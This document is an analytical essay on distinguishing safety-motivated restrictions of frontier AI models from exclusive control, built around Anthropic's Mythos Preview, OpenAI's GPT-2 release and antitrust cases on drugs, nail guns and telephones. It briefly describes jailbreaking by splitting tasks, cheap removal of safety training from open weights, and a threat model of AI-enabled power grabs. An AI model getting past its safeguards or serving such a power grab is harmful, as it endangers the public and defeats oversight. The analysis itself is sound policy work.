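# Telling safety-motivated AI access restrictions from exclusive control

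## What access restrictions are and why they cause concern

An access restriction is any decision that limits who may use an AI model, which of its capabilities they get, or when. The most disputed restrictions apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access only to organisations it had chosen. Two months later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two newer models. Anthropic and the government each gave security as the reason.

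That reason may be good. But withholding a powerful tool from most people also gives the remaining users an advantage over everyone else, and the restriction looks much the same from outside whether that advantage is a side effect or the purpose. Critics fear exclusive control, in which one actor or a small group decides, unchecked, who may use a powerful model and keeps its full use for itself.

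### Ways to hold a model

Most people use a frontier model through a public app, typically a chat window. Companies and programmers more often use a programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model and receive its answers. Either way, the model stays on computers that the developer runs or rents, so the developer keeps a good deal of power over it after release. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a host can do: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, spot unusual activity, cut off a user, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model.

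A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, gives up control over how the model is used. Anyone who downloads the weights can run, alter and share the model without the developer's knowledge, and no one can recall the copies. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. Safety tests on the original model are therefore weak evidence of how safe altered copies are.

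The remaining forms of access are not available to the public. Under an arrangement called trusted access, a developer may give vetted users a version with some safeguards lifted, because a security researcher sometimes has to write a working attack to prove that a flaw is real. The developer's staff also use its models internally, including to build the next ones, and may have a "helpful-only" version that follows any instruction. A restriction on customers does not cover this internal use unless someone extends it to staff.

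These safeguards are training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. One common filter is a classifier, a smaller automated system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. A strict classifier can stop a hospital's security team from testing its own network, while a loose one can let an intruder's request through. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, for instance by splitting a forbidden task into parts that each look harmless. Jailbreaks turn up regularly, so a developer can reasonably doubt that filters alone make a dangerous model fit for release. People with different interests disagree about how much a particular jailbreak matters. Such a disagreement was part of what led to the American order of June 2026, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (2026), a commentary by Louise Marie Hurel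 of RUSI, a London defence institute.

Restrictions can limit who gets access to a model, which capabilities they get, or when they get them. Anthropic's terms limit who gets access by barring companies controlled from China or Russia from all of its models. On capabilities, Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, reports that the public versions of Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 restrict high-risk cyber work, while vetted security professionals can get looser versions. On timing, the US executive order of June 2026 envisions a voluntary arrangement that would let the government examine certain models before any other partner does. Developers combine these limits in tiered access, which gives different users different versions of a model or different levels of its safeguards.

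### Two readings of the same act

Access restrictions can be read as protective, meant to keep a dangerous capability from people who would misuse it. The developer can't identify all of those people in advance, and it can't take back published weights, so it starts with users who have an obvious defensive need and widens access as it learns more. RUSI criticizes how governments and companies now make decisions about access, but still counts vetting, a controlled environment and managing liability among the reasonable arguments for tiered access.

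On the control reading, the same restriction gives a few actors an advantage that nobody else can contest. People who hold this view can still accept that the danger is real. Databricks co-founder Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but objects that a handful of private companies are coming to decide who can work at the frontier. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) makes the narrower commercial point that defenders, who used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete on access to models, which AI companies help to allocate. Tanabe (2026) of the Daiwa Institute of Research in Japan, in *Why Is Cutting-Edge AI Not Made Available to the General Public?*, thinks the supply of models may split into two tiers. Stimson Center's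 *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that governments can also use AI risk measures as political leverage over industry, and concludes that restricting advanced models does more harm than good in the long run.

The best data so far fit both readings of access restrictions, as a safety measure and as exclusive control. Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, used public records of software flaws to study the large US firms that got Mythos Preview early. Compared with Chinese technology firms, which could not get it, they more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they took no longer than before to fix them. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch, and the number exploited did not change. The head start for defenders seems to have worked as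 intended. But the same figures also measure what the excluded firms missed, and Mosk concludes that the restricted release creates an asymmetry in software security between firms in different countries.

The study's comparison is limited because Anthropic picked the firms and the Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules. A more important limit for choosing between the readings is that the study compares firms that had the model with firms that did not. It includes no case in which everyone, including attackers, had the model, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from restricting access.

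### From unequal access to political power

An advantage in fixing software is some way from an advantage nobody can contest. The literature on AI-enabled power concentration tries to fill in what lies between. Stead and Hobbs (2026), in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours even when others resist. Extreme concentration, for them, requires that AI help a small group acquire power, that the group use it to disempower a majority of people, and that the result become too entrenched to contest or reverse. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* covers similar ground and draws largely on *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Put together, the argument runs like this:

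1. A gap in capability opens. It may open gradually, as one company or country builds up a lead, or rapidly, if AI systems start to improve their own successors inside one laboratory. It may also open at once, if someone hacks a system, builds in a hidden loyalty, or takes control of it by policy or force.
2. The holder uses AI for work that used to need people. Software can be copied, so with enough computing power a single person could direct what amounts to an army of AI agents.
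3. The holder turns that strength on others. A developer's staff might take over institutions that depend on their systems, a commander might make automated forces obey him alone, or an elected leader might use AI surveillance to subdue the opposition. An economic version needs no force: a company that runs services on which governments depend can dictate terms.
4. The others cannot undo it. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse, and company heads have needed boards and senior executives. If loyal AI systems do the work, refusal loses its force, and if a lead in AI feeds on itself, no rival catches up.

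The argument depends on whether AI can replace the cooperation of other people. Earlier technologies also gave their owners large advantages, but an owner who wanted to use them to rule still had to persuade or pay many people, any of whom might not cooperate. If AI agents are unreliable, or if institutions keep people in key positions, the argument fails after its first step.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. It also denies that wide access is automatically safe. 80,000 Hours likewise recommends sharing powerful capabilities broadly as a check on power grabs but warns that broad sharing carries risks of its own. Open access would also leave some routes to concentration. Stead and Hobbs describe a developer that makes its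 systems widely available and still captures almost all of the economic benefit, and they note that three companies control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

The argument supports paying attention to how wide a gap a restriction creates, how long the gap lasts, and whether anyone outside can challenge it. It does not show that a developer should release a dangerous model. Present restrictions also haven't brought anyone near the fourth step. Mosk's firms got safer software from their access, which is valuable but doesn't let them overrule a court.

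### Five features to look for

Motives are hard to observe, but the terms of a restriction are often visible. The most useful terms for inferring a motive are those that are easy to accept for someone who only wants to reduce a risk but hard to accept for someone who wants to keep an advantage. Five features fit that description reasonably well.

**Published criteria.** The restrictor states publicly what triggers the restriction and what an applicant must show to gain access. If the rule follows from an assessed risk, publishing it does the restrictor little harm, although it may have to withhold test details that would help attackers. Publishing is riskier for a restrictor that wants control, because a rival that meets the rule then has grounds to demand access. RUSI contrasts the EU's AI Act, which sets out in statute when officials may demand access to a model, with the US executive order,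 under which a classified threshold determines which models the government previews.

**Proportionality** requires that a restriction be no broader, stricter or longer than the assessed risk calls for. That risk is measured as marginal risk, meaning what a model adds beyond what people can already do with other available tools. Toh and Jain want access to narrow as capability, autonomy and potential harm rise, and they warn against using worry about frontier systems to justify locking down low-risk ones. A sincere developer loses customers and goodwill through excess restriction without improving safety, while a developer seeking control benefits from the excess. For example, the danger of cyberattacks does not explain a restriction that also blocks help with chemistry homework.

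**Independent review** means examination by a body that neither made the decision nor gains from it. Developers mostly assign their own tiers today, which Toh and Jain describe as fast but without independent verification. Statutory thresholds have authority but are slow and coarse, and Toh and Jain prefer an independent evaluation body. A developer that sincerely fears a capability should want to know if it has overestimated or underestimated the danger, while one whose stated reason is a pretext risks being exposed by the review. The reviewer needs enough access to find anything, and RUSI reports that the field has no shared understanding of what "sufficient" access is.

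**Equal treatment of rivals and governments** means that applicants who pose the same risk get the same terms, whether they are customers, competitors or states. A developer that restricts access for safety can accept this rule, because a model's capacity for harm does not depend on whether its user competes with the developer. It can still refuse an applicant with poor security. This rule is the hardest of the five for a developer seeking exclusive control to accept, because it would lose its advantage if rivals got the same access. Governments can also cause unequal treatment. RUSI points out that being named a trusted partner of the US government may be worth money to a company, and that companies that negotiate with Washington one at a time are easier to capture than companies with a common standard.

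**Sunset terms** set a date or condition on which a restriction ends unless someone justifies it again. The marginal risk shrinks as defenders repair their systems and other developers release similar models, so someone worried about the risk would want to review the restriction anyway, while someone who values the advantage it gives would rather leave the burden of proof on outsiders indefinitely. It also helps to ask for the reason behind the length of a restriction. RUSI, for example, asks whether the executive order's thirty days of pre-release access are the minimum a cyber review needs or just the period that proved negotiable.

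None of these is decisive, not least because careful safety practice itself narrows access and can leave some of them out.

OpenAI set an early precedent in February 2019, when it released a small version of its text generator GPT-2 and withheld the full one for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company was "not sure that it is the right decision today" and would discuss the strategy again in six months. Its authors included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, while four research organisations studied the full model. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. In November it published the full model, including the weights, and reported no strong evidence of misuse so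 far. OpenAI had explained the restriction publicly, set a date to reconsider it and eventually lifted it, but the company chose which outside researchers could study the model, and nobody outside it could have overruled its decisions.

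## Drugs, nail guns and telephones: safety rules used against competitors

Companies in older industries have also restricted products, cited safety as the reason, and shut out competitors in the process. Unlike with GPT-2, someone outside the company could overrule it in the disputes that followed. The competitors often alleged pretext, meaning that the stated reason was not the real one. Pretext is hard to prove directly, so much of the argument was about whether the company could have used a less exclusive remedy, a measure that would have dealt with the danger about as well and still let the competitor in. A company's safety argument looks weaker if the company ignored or refused such a remedy.

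### Drug samples and the CREATES Act

Thalidomide can cause severe birth defects. The American company Celgene sold it as Thalomid, along with a related drug, Revlimid, and doctors use both to treat several cancers. According to the law firm Mintz, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made Celgene restrict the distribution of both drugs because of the danger to unborn children. The restrictions are part of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a safety programme that the FDA can require when a drug's benefits would not otherwise outweigh its risks. The strictest programmes contain "elements to assure safe use", which can control who prescribes, dispenses or receives the drug.

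To sell a cheaper generic version of a drug, a company has to prove to the FDA that its version is equivalent to the brand. It generally needs 1,500 to 5,000 units of the brand drug for this comparison, according to *Statement from FDA Commissioner Scott Gottlieb, M.D., on new agency efforts*. It would normally buy them from a wholesaler, but if wholesalers aren't allowed to sell to it, it has to ask the brand maker, whose profits the generic would reduce.

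The generic maker Mylan started work on its version of Thalomid in September 2003. Mylan alleged that Celgene's distribution programme kept it from buying samples through wholesalers (U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, 2014). It then asked Celgene for samples. According to the law firm Carlson Caspers, Celgene refused because it had no obligation to sell to a potential competitor and because a sale would conflict with the REMS procedures, which Celgene had itself written. The first reason would apply equally to a harmless drug. The second depends on whether Mylan could handle the capsules safely, and according to FDA Law Blog's *New Jersey District Court Issues First Written Opinion in REMS Antitrust Litigation* (2015), Mylan said the FDA had already found its precautions acceptable.

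Mylan sued in 2014 and called the safety argument a pretext. Celgene replied that it had no duty to assist potential competitors and that its patents gave it a right to withhold sales. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, voted 4 to 1 in June 2014 to submit its views to the court. The FTC (2014) took no position on the facts, but said that the law did not bar Mylan's claims and that Celgene's legal position could seriously threaten competition in the industry. The judge let the monopolisation claims go ahead that December. Mylan's own lawyers at Saiber (2018) report that they later defeated Celgene's request for judgment without a trial. Neither ruling decided whether the safety argument was a pretext, and by then fifteen years had passed since Mylan began its work.

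Other companies besides Celgene drew complaints. In May 2018, the FDA published a list of companies that might be blocking access to samples (Fortune 2018). The list covered 164 inquiries about 52 drugs, with Celgene and Actelion at the top, according to Citeline's *REMS Abuse Website*. Gottlieb said many of the drugs had no REMS that restricted distribution, so no FDA safety rule prevented a sale. In an earlier lawsuit, the generic maker Roxane alleged that Actelion had restricted distribution of its drug Zavesca, which had no REMS at all, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet. These complaints came from companies with money at stake, however, and HealthLeaders noted that the FDA had not investigated or confirmed them.

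For drugs that did have a strict REMS, the FDA already had a less exclusive remedy. A generic company could submit its testing plan, and FDA staff would check whether its protections were comparable to those of the brand's programme. If they were, the FDA could write to tell the brand maker that the REMS didn't prevent a sale. It had sent 21 such letters by May 2018. A letter removed the brand maker's excuse for refusing, but it didn't get the generic company its samples. *Say My Name, Say My Name*, by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, pointed out that the law already forbade drug makers to use these safety elements to block or delay a generic. But a generic company that was refused samples still faced a long antitrust case. According to the generic makers' trade group, the Association for Accessible Medicines (2014), Congress had considered a direct duty to sell in 2007 and 2012, and dropped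 it both times.

Congress finally acted in December 2019 with the CREATES Act, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*. For a drug with a strict REMS, it works as follows:

1. The generic company asks the FDA for authorisation to obtain the drug. The FDA must grant it within 120 days if the company accepts the conditions that the agency considers necessary. If the tests involve human trials, the company must also provide protections comparable to those of the REMS.
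2. The company sends the brand maker a written request and a copy of the authorisation. The price may not exceed the drug's wholesale list price, and the brand maker may not add conditions of its own.
3. If the brand maker has not delivered enough of the drug 31 days later, the company can sue.
4. If the company wins, the court orders the sale without delay and awards legal costs. If the brand maker had no legitimate business justification for the delay, or disobeys the order, the court adds a payment large enough to deter such conduct, up to all the revenue the drug earned in the meantime.

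To get the samples, the company has to prove that it asked properly, with the FDA's approval, and did not receive them. It does not have to prove that the brand maker had a bad motive. The brand maker can defend itself by showing, for example, that it had no stock or that it made a fair offer in time.

The Act also addresses the concerns an honest brand maker might have, so one that cared only about birth defects would have little reason to object. The FDA states in its authorisation that the sale does not violate the REMS. The brand maker is not liable if the generic company mishandles the drug during testing. The REMS stays in force for everyone else, so patients can't get thalidomide any more easily than before.

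LSIPR's *CREATES Act unfairly tips the scales to generics*, an article in a journal of life-science patent law, argues that a generic company could repeatedly demand excessive amounts of a drug. The statute does define a sufficient quantity as whatever the generic company determines it needs for its tests and application. That gives a buyer a lot of discretion when the product is dangerous, even though the FDA can set safety conditions.

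### Hilti and the rival nails

Nobody disputed that thalidomide was dangerous, and the FDA had required the restrictions on it. Hilti, a Liechtenstein company that dominated the European market for nail guns, decided on its own that its competitors' products were unsafe.

In a Hilti nail gun, an exploding cartridge drives a piston, which drives the nail. The cartridges sit in a plastic strip made for that brand of gun, and Hilti held patents on its strips. Two British firms, Eurofix and Bauco, sold nails that fitted Hilti guns, but builders couldn't use the nails without the strips. Hilti supplied some customers with strips only if they also bought its nails. It cut discounts for customers who bought strips alone, got its Dutch distributor to stop supplying strips for export to Britain, and refused to honour the guarantee on guns that had fired other makers' nails. In 1987 the European Commission,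 which enforces European competition law, fined Hilti six million ECU, the euro's predecessor.

Hilti challenged the fine and argued that safety justified its conduct. It produced technical reports on defects in the rival nails and legal opinions on a manufacturer's duty of care. A weak nail fired by an explosive charge is a plausible hazard. But Hilti had already admitted to the Commission that less restrictive measures would have achieved its aim.

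The Court of First Instance rejected Hilti's defence in *Hilti AG v Commission of the European Communities* (1991). Britain had laws against dangerous products and misleading claims, and authorities to enforce them, yet Hilti had never asked those authorities to rule on the nails. Hilti said that doing so would have harmed its competitors more than its own actions did. The court reasoned that if the authorities had banned the nails, the competitors would have lost nothing to which they had a right. If the authorities had disagreed with Hilti, it "would have had great difficulty in persisting in its allegations". A complaint was therefore risky for Hilti mainly if its evidence was poor.

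The Commission had gone further and inferred that Hilti mainly wanted to protect its commercial position. It argued that Hilti had never written to either competitor about safety, had told its salesmen not to put criticism of the rival nails in writing, and had not warned users. By the Commission's reading, one of Hilti's legal experts thought a warning was the first thing a careful manufacturer owed its customers. Hilti said it had held back from public warnings because Eurofix might sue.

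The judges did not need that conclusion. They held that it is not a dominant company's job to remove products from the market on its own initiative because it regards them, "rightly or wrongly", as dangerous. Hilti would have lost on this reasoning even if it sincerely believed its technical reports. The judgment is therefore good authority on who may decide that a competitor's product is unsafe, but weaker evidence that Hilti was lying.

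Hilti could easily have dealt with bad nails through a quality condition that left good ones on sale. In 1987, shortly before the fine, it promised the Commission that it would sell strips without nails and honour its guarantee when customers used other makers' nails of matching quality. It also promised to report each quarter on every refusal to supply and the reason for it, and to keep to these terms for as long as it remained dominant.

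### AT&T and foreign attachments

Unlike Hilti, which claimed to have tested the products it shut out, the American telephone company AT&T banned other companies' equipment without examining it. The telephone companies' tariffs, the terms of service that they filed with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), forbade customers to attach anything "not furnished by the telephone company". A customer who broke the rule could lose the line. The telephone companies also supplied equipment themselves, and according to the Arizona Court of Appeals (1982), the company in Arizona had a monopoly on that business before 1968.

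The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto the telephone and kept people nearby from overhearing the caller. Its maker complained to the FCC in December 1948, having sold more than 125,000 since 1921. AT&T claimed that the clumsy device would leave more telephones off the hook, but the FCC dismissed this as largely conjecture. The FCC still sided with AT&T in December 1955. The device could make the caller's voice up to 13 decibels quieter and somewhat distorted, and the FCC called this an injury to the telephone system.

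The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, in *Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle, Petitioners, v. United States of America* (1956), reversed the decision. The judges found no evidence of harm to the system or to the public. Only the two people on the call heard the difference, and AT&T accepted that a caller could get the same effect with a cupped hand. The judges held that a customer has a right to use a telephone in ways that are "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". In a footnote, they added that it "seems inherently unfair" that AT&T could sell its own equipment until the FCC stopped it, while a competitor had to wait for the FCC's permission. The case had been pending at the FCC for more than four years after the final arguments.

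After the ruling, the FCC ordered AT&T to drop any rule against devices that did no harm. AT&T's revised tariff, filed in 1957, still forbade customers to connect their telephones to other communication systems. The ban covered the Carterfone, a cradle that linked an ordinary telephone to a two-way radio so that a caller could speak to someone in a vehicle or in the field. Thomas Carter's company sold about 3,500 Carterfones between 1959 and 1966, while telephone companies warned customers that the device was illegal. Carter brought an antitrust suit, and the court sent the technical questions to the FCC.

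AT&T argued that it was responsible for the whole network, so it needed absolute control over every part. It said outside equipment would divide that responsibility, and the makers of that equipment would resist network improvements that made their products obsolete. The FCC's hearing examiner found the Carterfone harmless but worried about what other devices might do, and would have left the general ban in place. The FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) struck down the whole ban because it covered "harmless as well as harmful devices". The commissioners also found the ban discriminatory, because AT&T allowed its own connecting equipment. They considered it irrelevant whether the telephone companies had known the Carterfone was harmless, since the companies had barred it without regard to its effects. AT&T could still set reasonable technical standards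 and exclude devices that caused actual harm. It could change the standards when the network changed, and owners of old equipment would have to adapt.

AT&T's next move showed how much power the writer of a standard keeps. Its new tariffs of January 1969 let customers attach other makers' equipment through "protective connecting arrangements", according to History of Computer Communications' *AT&T and Computer Inquiry I 1969*, and modem makers needed years more to win open competition. The telephone company supplied the protective device. Objectors told the FCC that the new tariffs still banned customers' own signalling units, harmful or not, and so again assumed harm in advance. The FCC let the tariffs stand for the time being. Nicholas Johnson, the commissioner who had written the Carterfone decision, dissented in the FCC's *American Telephone and Telegraph Co. (A.T.&T.) "Foreign Attachment"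 Tariff Revisions* (1968).

The FCC settled the matter in the second half of the 1970s with registration rules known as Part 68, which set technical limits to protect the network and its workers from hazards such as dangerous voltages and excessive signal power. A manufacturer that showed its equipment met the limits could register it, and customers could then plug it in directly. AT&T could no longer veto competitors' equipment.

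### What carries over to AI

A company's refusal to use a remedy is evidence of its motive only if the remedy was available. Hilti could have written to the British authorities at any time. A brand-name drug maker that had an FDA letter knew the agency saw no safety obstacle to the sale. AT&T's case is less clear because nobody had yet written a neutral standard, although AT&T had the engineers to propose one and had decades to do so.

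For AI models, most such remedies do not exist yet. The FDA could answer the narrow question of whether two companies' precautions were comparable, and the FCC could measure a voltage. No agency can certify in the same way that an applicant will handle a frontier model safely, and there is no settled test for this. A developer that, like Hilti, decides for itself who is safe enough may therefore be doing so by choice or because no outside body can decide. The comparison is more useful when the developer has an alternative, such as published criteria, outside review or equal terms for competitors. If it rejects these without a reason related to the risk, the inference from Hilti starts to apply.

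A regulator would not be enough either. The FCC supported AT&T's ban on a plastic cup with no evidence that the cup harmed the network, and then left the 1957 tariff in place for eleven years. A regulator that depends on the dominant company for its technical knowledge may repeat the company's assumptions.

The products differ as well. A generic maker receives a few thousand capsules for a defined set of tests, and the tests use them up. A company with access to a frontier model gets a general-purpose tool, and the developer may not notice some of the ways the company uses it. A mistaken release could do more damage than a bad nail or a noisy telephone line, so a developer can reasonably be more cautious than the judges allowed Hilti to be.

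The competitors in these disputes also had a legal claim to be in the market. Congress wanted generic drugs, and American and European law protected independent makers of telephone attachments and nails. An AI company has no comparable right to a competitor's model, so a developer may not need a safety argument to refuse to supply a rival.

Finally, the old procedures were slow. Hush-A-Phone waited almost eight years for its ruling, and even under the CREATES Act, a generic company may wait about five months before it can sue over a drug with a strict REMS. By comparison, OpenAI's entire staged release of GPT-2 took nine months.

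## Claude Mythos Preview: access for selected organisations

No outside body could certify who would handle Claude Mythos Preview safely, so Anthropic chose the users itself. It announced the model on 7 April 2026 together with Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. Over the next six months, Anthropic admitted more organisations, released a filtered version to the public and published rules for applicants. Some explanations of why it withheld the model fit its actions in April but not these later changes.

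### What Anthropic announced

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could write its own exploits, the code that turns a flaw into an attack. In a few weeks it had found thousands of zero-days, flaws that a program's developers don't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it.

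Anthropic argued that attacks could become far more frequent and destructive if anyone could use these skills, and that it still needed safeguards to block the model's most dangerous outputs. It had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped to release models of the same class later, after trying out new safeguards on a less capable model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanies the model, states in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy sets out Anthropic's published rules for managing catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons, and the company judged those risks low for this model. Anthropic therefore withheld Mythos Preview at its own discretion, so outsiders couldn't look up in the policy what had triggered the restriction or what would end it.

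Anthropic named eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software. Most of the first 50 or so partners were American companies, according to The Manila Times' *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model* (2026). Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, and its terms limited the partners to security work. Its classifiers monitored requests for misuse but didn't block them.

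Anthropic published very little about how it chose these organisations. In the system card it called them "carefully vetted" but didn't describe the vetting. Maintainers of open-source software could apply through an existing programme, but the announcement offered no such route to a hospital or a small security firm.

Starting with companies whose software is widely used makes sense, because one repair then protects many people. Three of the launch partners, Amazon, Google and Broadcom, also had deals to provide Anthropic with computing capacity, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. All three would probably qualify on the importance of their software alone, so the overlap is poor evidence of favouritism. But a company that Anthropic left out could not tell whether it had failed a test or just lacked the right connections.

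### What the partners found and fixed

Anthropic had promised to report publicly within 90 days and did so after 45, on 22 May, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). The partners had together found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic had separately scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, where the model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were high or critical.

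Maintainers had fixed 75 of the estimated 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic gave the partners' results mostly as totals, because details of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. It promised more detail once users had installed the fixes. Anthropic did not explain in the update how it had selected the partners.

Five months after the launch, the security company VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of disclosed flaws. Of 26,153 findings, maintainers had fixed 202, and Anthropic had reported another 2,096 that had no confirmed fix. The total includes unverified findings, which makes the share of repairs look worse than it is, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. The large firms in Mosk's study coped better than these maintainers.

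The backlog of unfixed flaws weakens one argument for the restriction, because a head start is worth less to defenders who can't keep up with repairs. It could also become an argument for never lifting the restriction, because a developer that waits until the world's software is safe may wait forever if its model finds flaws faster than people fix them.

### The White House objection

Later in April, Anthropic planned to give access to about 70 more companies, for a total of roughly 120. The White House objected over two separate concerns, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, which relayed reports from Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal.

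The first concern was security, since more users meant more opportunities for misuse. The worry had some basis, because a small group from a private online forum got into Mythos Preview without permission on the day of the launch. Every new organisation adds staff and accounts through which that could happen again, although strict security conditions might deal with the problem better than a cap on the number of organisations.

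Second, officials feared that Anthropic didn't have enough computing capacity to serve 120 organisations without slowing down the government's own use, including by the National Security Agency (NSA). The Decoder, citing the Journal, reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who believed Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. Anthropic declined to comment, according to The Next Web.

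Keeping a power company out so that the NSA gets faster answers saves capacity but does nothing to prevent misuse. It gives priority for a scarce tool to an agency of the government making the objection. That priority may be justified, since the NSA's work can protect the public too, but the government would have to argue for it on those grounds. Instead, the public learned of it from press reports that relied partly on an anonymous official. About 50 organisations kept their access, so the reports don't support The Next Web's claim that the government had apparently tried to monopolise the model.

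Roughly a month later, Anthropic admitted about 150 new organisations, twice the number whose admission the White House had opposed. It mentioned several weeks of close collaboration with the government and others but did not explain what had changed. It required each new organisation to meet security requirements first, which would address the first concern. Extra computing capacity would have addressed the second, so it is unclear from the outcome which concern had mattered more.

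### From 50 partners to an application form

Anthropic announced the 150 new partners, from more than 15 countries, on 2 June in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). They included organisations in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic came its closest yet to stating a criterion when it said that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic and, for most partners, could affect more than 100 million people. The estimate covered only "most partners", so it wasn't a threshold every applicant had to pass. Anthropic did not publish its calculations, and the announcement did not include the security requirements.

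In the same post, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards robust enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. One week later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes it as a Mythos-class model with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological work. Existing partners got a less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, according to Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026).

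A week is a short time to solve a problem that no company had solved. Anthropic may have had the safeguards almost ready and been cautious about announcing them early, or it may have lowered its standard. Either way, an outsider who took the 2 June statement at face value would have expected a much longer wait.

A US order temporarily suspended both models in June. From 21 August, business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code through a product called Claude Security, without direct access to the model. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but can't give the model other instructions. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic argued that direct access carries the greatest risk because it lets a malicious user steer the model. Anthropic planned to build Mythos 5 into other companies' security products in the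 same way.

This is a less exclusive remedy, like those Hilti could have used for its competitors' nails. It gives customers much of the protection with little of the danger. Anthropic offered it four and a half months after the launch, although the scanner was already running on weaker public models by May. Anthropic may have needed the time to make sure that nobody could misuse Mythos through the scanner, but a critic can fairly ask whether it could have offered this sooner.

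Anthropic finally published detailed criteria on 6 October, in the rules of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Applicants choose among three tiers:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as analysing malicious software and confirming flaws. Individuals can apply as well as organisations. They must prove their identity and describe their work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- **Red Team Access** covers authorised test attacks and the writing of exploits. It is open only to organisations, for up to 75 users each. A security-testing firm can qualify with, for example, a recognised accreditation or recent credit for discovering a flaw.
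- **Specialized Access** covers test attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, for up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier.

A rejected applicant can try again after seven days. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

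The programme also covers the later models Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells to the general public with its safeguards on, scored 67.6% on one of Anthropic's hacking tests with them off, higher than the restricted Mythos 5.1, which scored 61.7%. Anthropic has thus shifted from restricting a whole model to restricting particular uses, mainly in hacking and biology.

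### GPT-5.5 and the marginal risk

On 23 April, sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which attackers might be able to use instead. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both models on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack in which the model must complete 32 steps to take over a company's network. AISI estimates that this would take a human 20 hours.

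AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI later reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that GPT-5.5 also finished in 3 of 10 runs, and a newer version of Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

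GPT-5.5 therefore matched the Mythos version AISI tested first. The gap to the newer version may be real, but ten runs each are too few to establish it (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.37). AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", provides better evidence of a Mythos lead. The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 runs, and no model had completed it before. The two models were close again on AISI's six longest single tasks. Mythos solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and did the same on the sixth once AISI lifted its limit on how much text the model could process.

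AISI doesn't state in either post whether it tested the models with their safeguards on, and this affects what the comparison means. If GPT-5.5 completed the attack with its public safeguards on, an ordinary customer could probably have got the same help. In that case, a public release of Mythos Preview would have added less danger than Anthropic feared, and the restriction would have started to look excessive within weeks.

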